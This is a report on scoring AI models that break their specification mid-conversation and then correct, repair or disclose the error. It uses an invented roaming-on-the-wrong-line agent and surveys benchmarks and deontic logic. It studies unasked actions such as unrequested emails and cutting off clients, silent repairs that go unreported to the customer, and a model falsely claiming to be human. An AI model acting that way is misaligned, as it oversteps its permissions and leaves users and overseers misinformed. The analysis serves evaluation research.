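# Scoring recovery and self-correction after a model breaks its specification mid-conversation

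## What counts as a violation and what counts as recovery

A model specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Evaluators score a model by comparing its behavior in conversations with the specification and recording where it falls short. Scoring gets difficult when a model breaks a rule mid-conversation and then corrects itself, admits the mistake or undoes the damage. The conversation then contains both a violation and behavior that most people would want to encourage, and it is not obvious what label or score it should get.

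*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which apply whatever anyone tells the model, from defaults, which a user or a developer (a business that builds a product on the model) can change. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The Model Spec requires the model to follow legitimate developer instructions, so ignoring one counts as a violation even though the instruction itself appears nowhere in the Model Spec.

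Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment". They acknowledge that clear rules "make violations easier to identify", while judgment adapts better to new situations but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. For some clauses, then, the grader (the person, program or model that judges the conversation) has to use judgment even to decide whether a violation occurred.

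In this report, a violation is any action or statement by the model that breaks a clause of its specification, or an instruction that the specification tells it to follow, whether or not the model intended it. A model that misreads a digit and edits the wrong record has committed a violation, and so has one that knowingly ignores the rule, though a grader may well want to treat the two differently.

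Adherence is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches its specification, and there is no settled way to measure it. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, lists reliable and standardised measurement among the open research questions and doubts that the public would learn much from the difference between 95% and 98% adherence. Clauses that ban a certain kind of content are also far easier to check than clauses that require a model to balance two competing principles well. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's own test suite as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec. The suite uses a small number of representative scenarios to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible.

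Most examples in the Model Spec are short, with a request, a good response and a bad one. OpenAI says they are not meant to simulate a full conversation. The format works for a single answer because the user receives it all at once, nothing happens in the meantime, and the grader has one thing to judge.

A trajectory is the full record of a conversation or agent run, including the messages, the model's calls to outside software (its "tools") and the results that come back. Timing matters because each action changes something, and the user may rely on that change before the next turn begins. The model can break a rule in turn 3 and everything can still be back in order by the end.

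New duties can also arise during a conversation. "Change only the line the customer names" applies from the start, while "Acknowledge your error" applies only after the model has made an error. Logicians call the second kind a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect because another has been broken. A model that errs and then says nothing may therefore have committed two violations, and a grader who looks only for the original breach will miss the second.

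### An illustration: roaming on the wrong line

In this invented case, a phone company uses an AI agent to handle account changes and has instructed it to change only the line that the customer names. A customer with several lines on one account asks for roaming on one of them. The conversation has six assistant turns. In turn 3, the agent enables roaming on the wrong line and the tool returns a success message. The message is accurate in that roaming is now on, but the tool has no information about which line the customer meant. Five versions of the conversation differ in what the agent does. Any recovery comes in turn 5.

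| Version | Does the agent change the wrong line in turn 3? | Does it restore the setting? | Does it tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing to restore | Nothing to tell |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | No | No |

Whether the customer's intended line ends up with roaming is a separate question of task success, and the illustration leaves it aside.

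Recovery covers anything the model does after a violation to put it right. It has three parts. Correction means returning to compliant behaviour or withdrawing a wrong statement. Repair, which some papers confusingly call "correction", means restoring what the violation changed in the world, such as a file, a setting or a payment. Disclosure means telling the affected user, or whoever oversees the model, that the violation happened.

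Versions C and D show that repair and disclosure can occur separately. In C, the model corrects the setting without telling the customer, while in D it tells the customer but leaves roaming on.

Correction can also occur alone. An example in the October 2025 Model Spec involves a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints and never the full solution. Suppose such a tutor gives away a solution in one turn and goes back to hints in the next, without comment. It has corrected its behaviour without disclosing the breach or repairing it, since the student has already seen the answer. An agent can also repair or disclose a breach without correcting its behaviour, for example by restoring one setting and then altering another line that nobody mentioned, or by confessing to a breach and carrying on with it.

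Correction in the minimal sense, where the model only stops violating its specification, is weak evidence of anything. In version E, an agent that makes no further changes in turns 4 to 6 has stopped breaking the company's rule, but it has not put anything right.

Self-correction is recovery that the model begins without being told that something is wrong. The table does not show whether B qualifies. B qualifies if the agent rereads the request and spots the mismatch, but not if the customer writes in after turn 4 to ask why the other phone has just received a roaming notice, even if the agent then takes the same steps in turn 5.

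Residual harm is the harm that remains after the model's best repair. There can be some even in B, because someone may have been abroad with the other phone between turns 3 and 5, and switching roaming off does not cancel charges already incurred. In C the customer would find the same charges on a bill with no explanation. In D the exposure continues, although the customer can now do something about it. In E it continues and nobody is aware of it, but if that phone never leaves the country, there may be no harm. Residual harm depends partly on luck and partly on how severe and reversible the original act was.

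The five versions assume that the company permits its agent to reverse its own mistaken changes. The company's rule forbids changes to any line the customer has not named, and read literally, that includes restoring a line the agent changed by mistake. Without the assumption, a strict grader could therefore count the repair in B and C as a second violation. That reading is plausible, because in the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to stay within the agreed scope of a task even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Where a real instruction doesn't say whether the agent may reverse its mistakes, it is safer to tell the customer and ask first.

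### What the published specifications ask after a mistake

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it groups its guidance under five core values: care, human agency, faithfulness to what people intend, honesty and transparency, and harm minimization. The last two bear directly on mistakes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows, and that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

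The October 2025 version contains more detailed instructions about errors. Some of the wording may have changed since, but the general approach probably hasn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar".

In that version, OpenAI (2025) addressed mistakes in two places. After a significant error, or an action with side effects the user might not expect, the model should try to acknowledge the error immediately and then "course correct or ask for guidance". If it takes an action that breaks the chain of command, it must "immediately stop and proactively escalate to a human". A broader honesty clause supports both rules. Under it, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a lie by omission, and the model should be forthright about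 anything in its own actions that might surprise a reasonable user.

In the roaming case, these clauses require the agent to acknowledge the error and either correct course or ask what to do. The agent in D can therefore satisfy the error clause without repairing anything, as long as it tells the customer about the problem and asks how to proceed. Mentioning the problem and moving on would not be enough. The agent in C does not satisfy the clause, because it fixed the setting without telling the customer. Under OpenAI's wording, D ranks above C if the agent in D asks, although many people would probably prefer C if they looked only at the state of the account.

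Version B does well but leaves two questions open. If the agent recognised its error in turn 4 and waited until turn 5, it did not act "immediately". The clause also does not specify which human the agent should tell. The customer is a human, but the broken instruction came from the phone company, so a grader could reasonably accept an apology to the customer as full disclosure or also want a report to the company.

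The error clause and the honesty clause are defaults at the user level, so an explicit instruction from the phone company could override them. For instance, the company might tell its agent to report errors to a supervisor instead of the customer. The grader has to read the company's instructions before deciding that silence towards the customer was a violation.

OpenAI's guidance on side effects is firmer, since no user or developer can switch it off, and it mostly covers what to do before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date it to September 2025, when the company added principles for agents that act in the world. The model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and actions it can reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a dry run, and it should document what it did and how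 to undo it. Following this advice makes later repair possible. The roaming agent would note each line's previous setting before changing it, which takes little effort and would make turn 5 straightforward.

Anthropic approaches violations and recovery through Claude's character. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues rank being "broadly safe" first among Claude's priorities, by which they mean not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. They reason that training is imperfect and any given model may have flaws that humans need to find. A model that hides its mistakes makes those flaws harder to find. In their related programming example, Claude should admit when it cannot find a genuine way to make a user's tests pass, rather than write code that merely forces them to pass. The constitution also asks Claude to own its mistakes and be honest about them, but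 without excessive anxiety. On side effects, Chan notes that the constitution tells Claude to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions.

Neither company's document gives an evaluator a procedure for scoring recovery. The October 2025 Model Spec came closest, through the labels on its examples. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers Canberra is labelled "Compliant" and one that answers Sydney is labelled "Violation". A model that says Sydney, catches itself and gives Canberra is labelled "Minor issues". OpenAI gave the same label to a model that finds a wrong solution to a pair of simultaneous equations, checks it and sees that it fails, then works out the right one and apologises. In both examples, recovery improved the grade but did not raise it to that of a clean answer.

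These labels don't establish much more than that. In both examples the model makes and corrects its mistake in the same message, so the user never acts on the wrong answer and nothing outside the conversation changes. The model also corrects and discloses the mistake together, so the examples offer no guidance on a silent fix or on a confession without a fix. They may also no longer be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI removed what its release notes call "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that do not work through a problem before they reply. That guidance could easily have included examples of a model openly correcting itself mid-reply.

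Anthropic's constitution has no comparable labels, which is consistent with its preference for judgment. The evaluator of the roaming agent therefore has to supply a scoring rule, the procedure that turns a judged trajectory into a verdict or a number. Different rules can produce different verdicts on the same six turns. Much of the disagreement is about repair credit, meaning any increase in score that a model receives for correcting a violation. If B scores higher than E, the rule gives repair credit. If B scores as high as A, the error in turn 3 does not lower B's final score at all.

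## How existing evaluations score a conversation that contains a mistake

Evaluators already score models on multi-turn conversations, and how they combine the turns determines whether a recovery affects the score. Few chose their rule with recovery in mind. How they treat it mostly depends on whether the grader looks at one response, every response, the log of actions or the final contents of a database.

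To apply these rules to the roaming conversation, a grader first has to decide whether the agent's silence about its mistake is a violation. The narrow count includes only the wrong change in turn 3, while the wide count adds the silence from turn 4 until the agent tells the customer. OpenAI's error clause favours the wide count. The scores below assume that the agent otherwise complies, and that in version D it asks the customer what to do about the line it has left on roaming.

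### Grading one response

The simplest evaluations take a conversation, sample the model's next response and grade only that response. Guo and Wolfe's Model Spec Evals works this way, with 596 prompts covering 225 focus areas of the Model Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric that defines compliance for that scenario. In one, the developer has told the model to always answer with a single haiku, and the user asks for three.

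A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation, the response and the rubric, then gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median is the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant. The share of compliant responses ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

The record ends with the sampled response, so the model has no later turn in which to recover. A test writer could write the mistake into the prompt, since prompts may include earlier assistant messages. The graded response would then correspond to turn 5 in the roaming case. But the model would be correcting an error someone else wrote, which is a different test from catching its own. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations and tool use as next steps.

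A model can still correct itself within a single response, as in the Model Spec's Sydney and Canberra example. The 7-point scale allows a "minor issues" grade for such a response, but the cut-off then counts a 5 as a failure, the same as a 1. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a true-or-false verdict from the start. It tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts drawn from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's published principles, and a judge model decided whether each response adhered to the statement being tested.

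OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same approach for conversations already under way. Its standard safety evaluations measure whether the final response violates policy. To estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI resampled only the last assistant turn of real conversations with an older model. It used a similar method for internal coding runs, where a monitor classified the final turn by type and severity of misbehaviour.

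If the grader looks only at turn 6 of the roaming conversation, all five versions pass on the narrow count, whether or not the agent did anything about its mistake in turn 3. On the wide count, versions C and E fail because the agent is still keeping quiet about the mistake in turn 6.

### Grading every turn

The system card uses a different method for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user reacts to what the model says, so problems can build up over a long exchange. OpenAI describes this as evaluating "whether any assistant response violates policy", but it reports the share of assistant messages that comply. A conversation in which one of six assistant messages violates policy would fail under the rule OpenAI describes but score 83% under the one it uses for the reported number.

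*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen et al., 2025) also scores a dialogue by its share of successful turns, which it calls robustness. Its benchmark, EvolIF, tests whether a model can keep following instructions about such things as length, format and style while the user changes them and switches topics. A turn succeeds only if the response satisfies every instruction in force. GPT-5 had the highest robustness of ten models, averaging 66.4% over 150 dialogues.

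Under this rule, a turn in which the model recovers scores the same as an uneventful one. Versions B to E of the roaming conversation all score five out of six on the narrow count. The wide count separates them because it treats each silent turn as another failure. B and D score four out of six, or 67%, because the agent admits the mistake in turn 5, while C and E score two out of six, or 33%. The rule can therefore reward recovery, but only if the grader counts a failure to recover as a separate violation.

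When the score is a share of turns, a mistake also lowers it less in a longer conversation. The same wrong change in a sixty-turn conversation would lower the score by less than 2 points, although the customer's phone bill would be just as high.

Evaluators who worry about dilution can instead give the conversation the score of its worst turn. For multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate". The card does not specify whether the worst case is over turns, attempts or attack strategies. Scoring by the worst turn suits jailbreaks because an attacker who gets dangerous instructions in turn 3 still has them after the model apologises in turn 4. It is less well suited to a phone-line setting that can be changed back. Unlike the any-violation rule, a worst-turn score can distinguish a mild violation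 from a grave one, but B and E get the same score because their worst turns are equally bad on the narrow count.

### When one violation fails the whole conversation

An audit of Claude, GPT and Gemini models graded whole transcripts, and a single violation was enough for a conversation to count as a failure. The auditors split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets. For each tenet, they used an auditing tool called Petri to have an AI model play an adversarial user in conversations of up to 30 turns, often with tool calls. A judge model scored each transcript on 38 dimensions. If the scores crossed certain thresholds, a group of smaller models read the transcript alongside the specification and labelled it a confirmed violation, a borderline case or a false positive. Borderline cases went to another round, which allowed only a yes or a no.

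On Anthropic's constitution, the confirmed violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had four confirmed violations. On OpenAI's Model Spec, with a similar set-up, the rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 2.5% for GPT-5.2, though one passage of the write-up gives 1.5% for GPT-5.2. Models did worse on the other company's document, with GPT-5.2 at 15.0% on Anthropic's constitution and Sonnet 4.6 at 5.6% on the Model Spec.

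Several of the confirmed violations include a correction. A reasoning version of GPT-5.2 emailed a draft to a colleague when the user was only thinking aloud. The reviewers praised its correction but still confirmed the violation, with a severity of 4 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a network monitor, mistook a routine nightly sync for an attack and cut off 2,400 clients. It explained its error thoroughly, but that did not undo the 33-minute outage, and the violation was still rated 5. Opus 4.6 also claimed to be a human support agent and admitted otherwise only under pressure, a violation rated 6.

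Recovery therefore appears in the comments on these cases but does not affect the violation rate. It may have lowered the severity scores, but there is no way to tell, because the audit has no matching cases in which the model did the same thing without correcting it.

In Petri, the rule is stricter than it sounds because one transcript may contain several branches. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor can normally roll a conversation back and try another approach. The false claim to be human occurred in two of three branches, and the whole transcript counted as a violation. A rollback can also end a branch before the model has had a chance to correct itself. That study switched rollbacks off to simplify its measurements, and an evaluator interested in recovery would have good reason to do the same.

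*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same strictness to agents that operate websites. Its 375 tasks come with 3,057 policies, such as requiring the agent to ask before deleting a customer record or to keep out of the financial reports. The main score, called completion under policy, is 1 if the agent completes the task without violating any policy and 0 otherwise. A partial version accepts incomplete work but still requires zero violations.

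The three tested agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average and 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

An agent that deletes a record without asking gets 0, whether or not it then restores the record, because most of the checks search the log of the agent's actions, which still contains the deletion. A few checks look at the current page instead, and whether they catch an agent that went somewhere forbidden and then left depends on when they run. Scoring is more lenient across runs. Levy and colleagues count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent can break a policy twice and still receive full credit if it gets the third attempt right. When they required a compliant success on all three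 attempts, the best agent scored 5%.

### Checking the state of the system

A program can also compare the state of the simulated system with the state it should be in, without reading the conversation. This avoids the cost and inconsistency of a judge model, and the comparison reflects repairs without a separate check for them.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of how well models call software tools. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the code of the checker for its multi-turn section. After each user turn, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of a simulated service and a set of reference calls on another. The turn passes if the visible state of the two copies matches and every result of the reference calls also appears among the model's results. The checker doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model that deletes a file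 and recreates it scores the same as one that never touched it.

This gives a model full credit for repairing a mistake within the same turn. A repair in a later turn gets no credit, as Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Switchcraft*, because BFCL's score for a whole conversation requires every turn to pass. The roaming agent would have scored the same as version A if it had spotted its mistake and reversed it before finishing turn 3, but reversing it in turn 5 is too late to pass.

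Recovery within a turn seems to be common. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and found that between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. Their set-up probably inflates that range, since it pushed seven of the eight models to keep calling tools until they reached the limit of 21 calls. The exception, Kimi-K2.5, usually stopped when it was done, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call. A failed call is also much milder than a violation, because a rejected request usually changes nothing that would need repair.

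Other benchmarks check the state once, at the end. In τ-bench, where agents handle airline and retail customers, the agent has to reach a predefined goal state in the company's database, according to *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). B and C pass this kind of check, while D and E fail. Whether the agent told the customer doesn't affect the score unless the benchmark tests for it separately. Kovalenko and Redchych describe two more benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkBench, that also check for unwanted changes to the data. If the agent had already reversed a change, the result would depend on whether the change left a trace, such as a charge on the account.

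Kovalenko and Redchych replay the logged calls to count the faults that the state check misses. They labelled 24 of the 128 functions destructive because they delete or overwrite something, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. A conversation passes their stricter score only if it passes BFCL's checker and contains no unrequested destructive calls, no repeated writes and none of several other faults. The ranking of the 11 open models barely changed, but the top-scoring model lost 14.5 points because BFCL had passed conversations that contained unrequested destructive calls.

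BFCL scripts the user's messages in advance, so the user never answers the model's questions. A model that asks a question and waits makes no function call in that turn, and it fails whenever the reference solution includes one. A model that follows the Model Spec's error clause by asking for guidance would therefore usually fail the turn.

### Measuring recovery itself

Two recent evaluations report recovery as a number of its own. In EvolIF, Jia and colleagues compute a recovery score, REC, for each dialogue and then average over dialogues:

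REC = failed turns followed directly by a successful turn ÷ failed turns that have a next turn

Success means that the next response satisfies the instructions then in force, which is correction in the minimal sense. On the narrow count, the roaming agent fails turn 3 and complies in turn 4 in versions B, C, D and E, so each has a REC of 100%. Version A has no failures, so the denominator is zero and it gets no score.

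GPT-5 had the highest REC at 29.1% and Mistral-Large-3 the lowest at 15.8%. Much of this gap comes from how the benchmark ends a dialogue rather than from differences in the models' ability to get back on track. Jia and colleagues simulate a user who leaves after three failed turns in a row. Their printed formula swaps success and failure, but the text is clear. Every dialogue therefore ends in three failures. The first two count as failures without recovery, and the last is excluded because no turn follows it.

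The REC of a dialogue with F failures is therefore at most (F − 3) ÷ (F − 1). GPT-5 averaged 19.3 turns per dialogue and succeeded in 14.1, which leaves about 5.2 failures and a ceiling of roughly 53%. Mistral-Large-3 averaged 7.9 turns with 3.9 successes, for a ceiling of roughly 32%. Each model's REC was about half its ceiling.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, define recovery by the outcome. They replay an agent's tool calls in order and look for the first one that cannot run, perhaps because an argument is malformed or because the record it refers to does not exist yet. Their recovery rate is the share of runs that end in success among those that contained such a call. Overall success then splits into two parts:

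P(success) = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of runs with no invalid calls, s is the success rate of those runs, and r is the recovery rate, meaning the success rate of the other runs. In one condition, Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded, which gives a recovery rate of 73% and an overall success rate of 74%. The overall rate does not show that 93% of the successful runs included an invalid call.

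By this definition, none of the roaming versions contains a failure, because the phone company's system accepted the change to the wrong line and the call ran without error. An evaluator can still apply the formula to violations by counting turn 3 as the failure and the restored setting as the success. B and C then count as recovered, and D and E do not.

### The five versions under each rule

The table collects the rules, on the assumption that the customer's intended line ends up with roaming in every version, so only the treatment of the mistake varies. Rows marked "Silence counted" use the wide count, and the other rows use the narrow one.

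| Scoring rule | A: no mistake | B: repairs and tells | C: repairs only | D: tells only | E: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final response only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Final response only, silence counted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Any violating turn fails the whole | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Share of compliant turns | 100% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Share of compliant turns, silence counted | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
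| Worst moment | No violation | Severity of turn 3 | Severity of turn 3 | Severity of turn 3 | Severity of turn 3 |
| State after every turn (BFCL) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| State at the end | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Completion under policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REC | No score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| REC, silence counted | No score | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Restored after a violation | No score | Yes | Yes | No | No |

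The ranking of C and D depends on the scoring rule. A check of the final state and the recovery rate based on restored settings both rank the silent repair above the honest report, while every rule that penalizes silence ranks the honest report higher. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but they use different evidence. A database doesn't record whether the customer knows about the mistake, and a grader reading messages for candour may never look at the account. An evaluator who picks a rule for convenience therefore also takes a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether fixing a mistake matters more than telling the customer about it.

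The agent in version A never touched the wrong line, so it has no recovery rate, while the agent in E, which left roaming on and said nothing, has a REC of 100% on the narrow count. Evaluators who average recovery rates over many conversations will usually drop the undefined cases, so the average leaves out flawless conversations.

None of the rules ranks B below A and above both C and D, although most people probably would. The closest rule, the share of compliant turns with silence counted, ties B with D.

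### Why a better model can have a worse recovery rate

Recovery rates compare models on different errors, because each model is scored only on its own. A more capable model makes fewer errors, and the ones it does make may be the hardest to recover from.

Suppose 20 tasks in a test contain an easy trap and 10 contain a hard one. A weak model falls into all 30 and recovers from 18 of the easy errors and 2 of the hard ones, a recovery rate of 67%. A strong model avoids the easy traps, falls into the 10 hard ones and recovers from 4, a rate of 40%. The strong model has the lower rate even though it recovers from twice as many hard errors and leaves only 6 errors unrecovered, compared with the weak model's 10.

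*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of three models. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model, got 94% of answers right and corrected 16.7% of its errors, or about one error per hundred problems. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a Claude model 29.1%. These are old models answering set problems, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the selection effect does not depend on the model's generation.

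Rezaeian and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the underlying model and the tasks stay the same. They ran GPT-5.4 on 200 BFCL tasks with different ways of planning. With an unchecked plan, 106 runs contained an invalid call, and 88% of those runs recovered. When a verifier checked the plan first, only 12 runs contained an invalid call, and none recovered. Both versions succeeded on 94% of tasks. The number of runs that did not recover from an invalid call was also almost the same, about 13 with the unchecked plan and 12 with the checked one, so recovery rate alone would make the checked version look much worse than it was.

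Twelve runs are too few to estimate a recovery rate precisely, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 24%. The number of errors also doesn't fully explain the recoveries, because the same model with no separate plan had 61 runs with an invalid call and recovered from none. The kind of error probably matters more. An unchecked plan may produce many calls that fail for simple reasons, such as a missing identifier that the agent can look up and supply, while the errors in the other set-ups cause the task to fail.

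A high self-correction rate can be a bad sign. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some training methods produced high self-correction rates on mathematics problems but poor final accuracy. The paper suggests this may be due to forced correction, where the model revises its work whether or not it needs revising.

Selection also affects violation counts, because an agent that gives up early breaks few rules. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% while complying with the policies, a much smaller gap than the other two agents had. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager seldom getting far enough into a task for the policies to apply.

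Evaluators should at least publish the number of errors next to the recovery rate, as Rezaeian and colleagues do. The share of all runs that contain an unrecovered failure, (1 − q) × (1 − r) in their notation, is more useful for comparing models because it counts every run. It still scores a run that failed and recovered the same as one that never failed. That may be fair for rejected tool calls, but a phone company whose agent had changed 93 wrong lines and changed them back would want to know about all 93. Comparing only the ability to recover requires giving the models the same errors, which is why *SecondChance* (2026) resumes every agent from the same recorded mistake.

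## Whether a later correction should change the verdict

Evaluators may agree that version B of the roaming conversation should rank below A and above the rest but disagree about why its recovery counts, and their reasons lead to different scores. They can treat the wrong change in turn 3 as a permanent mark against the agent, as harm that a repair can cancel, or as evidence of how the agent will behave next time. They can also report the breach and the recovery as separate results and never combine them.

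### A breach that nothing later removes

The case for a permanent record is that the score is supposed to report whether the model followed its specification, and nothing the agent does in turn 5 can change the fact that in turn 3 it changed a line the customer had not named. On this view, version B fails. Audits that fail a whole conversation for one violation follow this reasoning. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies part of it in a training method for tool-using agents. Under that method, a repair can earn some credit, but it "does not erase the source defect" or lower its recorded severity.

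Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the developer has worded the rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, drew the relevant distinction for computer programs. They describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such runs. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run σ breaks a safety property P, there is a point i after which no continuation can satisfy it:

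σᵢβ is not in P, for every continuation β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run. Alpern and Schneider call such a bad thing "irremediable".

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Some continuation of a run still satisfies the property, however badly the run has begun. "After X, do Y" is a liveness property as long as Y remains possible.

The phone company could write its roaming rule in either form, and the verdict on version B changes with the wording.

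| Rule | A: no mistake | B: repairs and tells | C: repairs only | D: tells only | E: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change a line the customer has not named | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| After changing such a line, restore it and tell the customer | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| After changing such a line, restore it and tell the customer in the next turn | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
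| The first two rules together | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Version A passes the "after" rule because it never triggers it. On its own, that rule is too lenient, because an agent that changed the wrong line every day and always corrected it would get a perfect score.

If the verdict is a single pass or fail, exactly the same conversations pass under both rules together as under the "never" rule alone. A conversation that satisfies the "never" rule has no violation to follow up, so it automatically satisfies the "after" rule too.

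The "after" form also needs an end point. In version E the agent could still speak up in turn 7, so a grader can fail it only by treating the conversation as finished or by setting a deadline. A missed deadline fits Alpern and Schneider's definition of a "bad thing" because the agent can't meet it later. The word "immediately" in OpenAI's error clause sets such a deadline, so an agent in B that knowingly waited a turn broke that clause irreversibly, just as it had broken the original rule.

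### What the agent owes after the breach

B and E get the same result on a pass-or-fail record, even though the specification calls for an acknowledgement and only B's agent gives one. That is awkward for a score meant to show whether the model followed its specification.

The error clause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty triggered by a breach. The standard puzzle about these duties comes from Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint-Croix and Thomason) reproduces its four sentences almost word for word. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. All four can be true together, but in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, the first two imply that Jones ought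 to tell the neighbours and the last two imply that he ought not to.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a related oddity in the same logic, where someone who breaks a promise ends up with a duty to keep it and apologise for not keeping it. A rubric makes the same mistake if it requires every conversation to contain both "leaves other lines alone" and "tells the customer about the mistake", because version A then loses marks for not reporting a mistake that never happened. The second item should apply only after a breach, so the grader has to record the breach before judging the recovery.

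One solution the encyclopedia reviews, by the logicians Carmo and Jones, separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, you keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for. Once it is settled that you will not keep it, your actual duty is to apologise. The roaming agent's ideal duty was to leave the other line alone, and its actual duty after turn 3 was to restore the line and tell the customer. In version B it failed the ideal duty but met the actual one, and in version E it failed both.

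Saint-Croix and Thomason illustrate the same idea with a card game. Jones sees a queen and a two and chooses a card twice. Choosing the queen both times pays $500, never choosing it pays $350, choosing it only the second time pays $250, and choosing it only the first time pays nothing. Jones should start with the queen. If he starts with the two instead, he should choose the two again, because $350 is more than $250. That is the best he can do from there, but it is $150 less than he could have had. Likewise, the agent in B may have done everything right from turn 4 onwards. It would then get full marks from a grader who looks only at those turns, but not from one who compares the whole conversation with the best available one.

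Supporters of a permanent record can accept all this if they use the wide count, which counts silence as a further violation and so distinguishes B from E. Reducing the count to a single pass-or-fail verdict removes that difference.

But duties that follow a breach must not become an excuse for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the example of Doe, who ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. Doe can still avoid killing her, so it would be absurd to conclude that he has a duty to kill her gently merely because he is going to kill her. One common answer is that the secondary duty applies only once the breach is unavoidable. By the same reasoning, an agent in turn 2 cannot justify switching on roaming for the wrong line by planning to switch it off later.

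### When repair counts as compliance

In research on business-process compliance, which concerns whether a company's procedures meet its contracts and legal duties, a repaired breach can count as compliance. Governatori, Milosevic and colleagues (2007), in *On compliance of business processes with business contracts*, call a situation "ideal" if it breaks no rule, "sub-ideal" if it contains violations and the prescribed repair for each, and "non-ideal" if a violation remains unrepaired. They regard sub-ideal processes as "still compliant", though not optimal.

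In one example, an internet provider's service falls below the agreed quality. The contract requires the provider to replthe service within three days or, failing that, to refund the customer and pay a $1,000 penalty. The situation is sub-ideal if the provider replaces the service in time, or if it misses the deadline but pays both the refund and the penalty. Paying only the refund is non-ideal because the repair is incomplete.

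The phone company could write its roaming rule as a similar chain: leave other lines alone or, failing that, restore the line and tell the customer. Version A is then ideal, B is sub-ideal, and C, D and E are non-ideal. This ranks B below A and above the rest, which none of the existing scoring rules did. A third step, "failing that, tell the customer and ask what to do", would make D sub-ideal too. It would also give the agent something to do when restoration is impossible, as it was for 15 of the 129 errors in *SecondChance*.

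Governatori (2013), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, notes that some duties still apply after they are breached. An Australian telecommunications code gives companies two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email, and a company that misses the deadline still has to acknowledge it. Similarly, an agent that discloses late fulfils a duty it still has, but the disclosure is still late. Governatori also distinguishes strong compliance, which means violating nothing, from weak compliance, which means compensating for every violation. An evaluator could publish both rates for a model, and B would count only towards the weak compliance rate.

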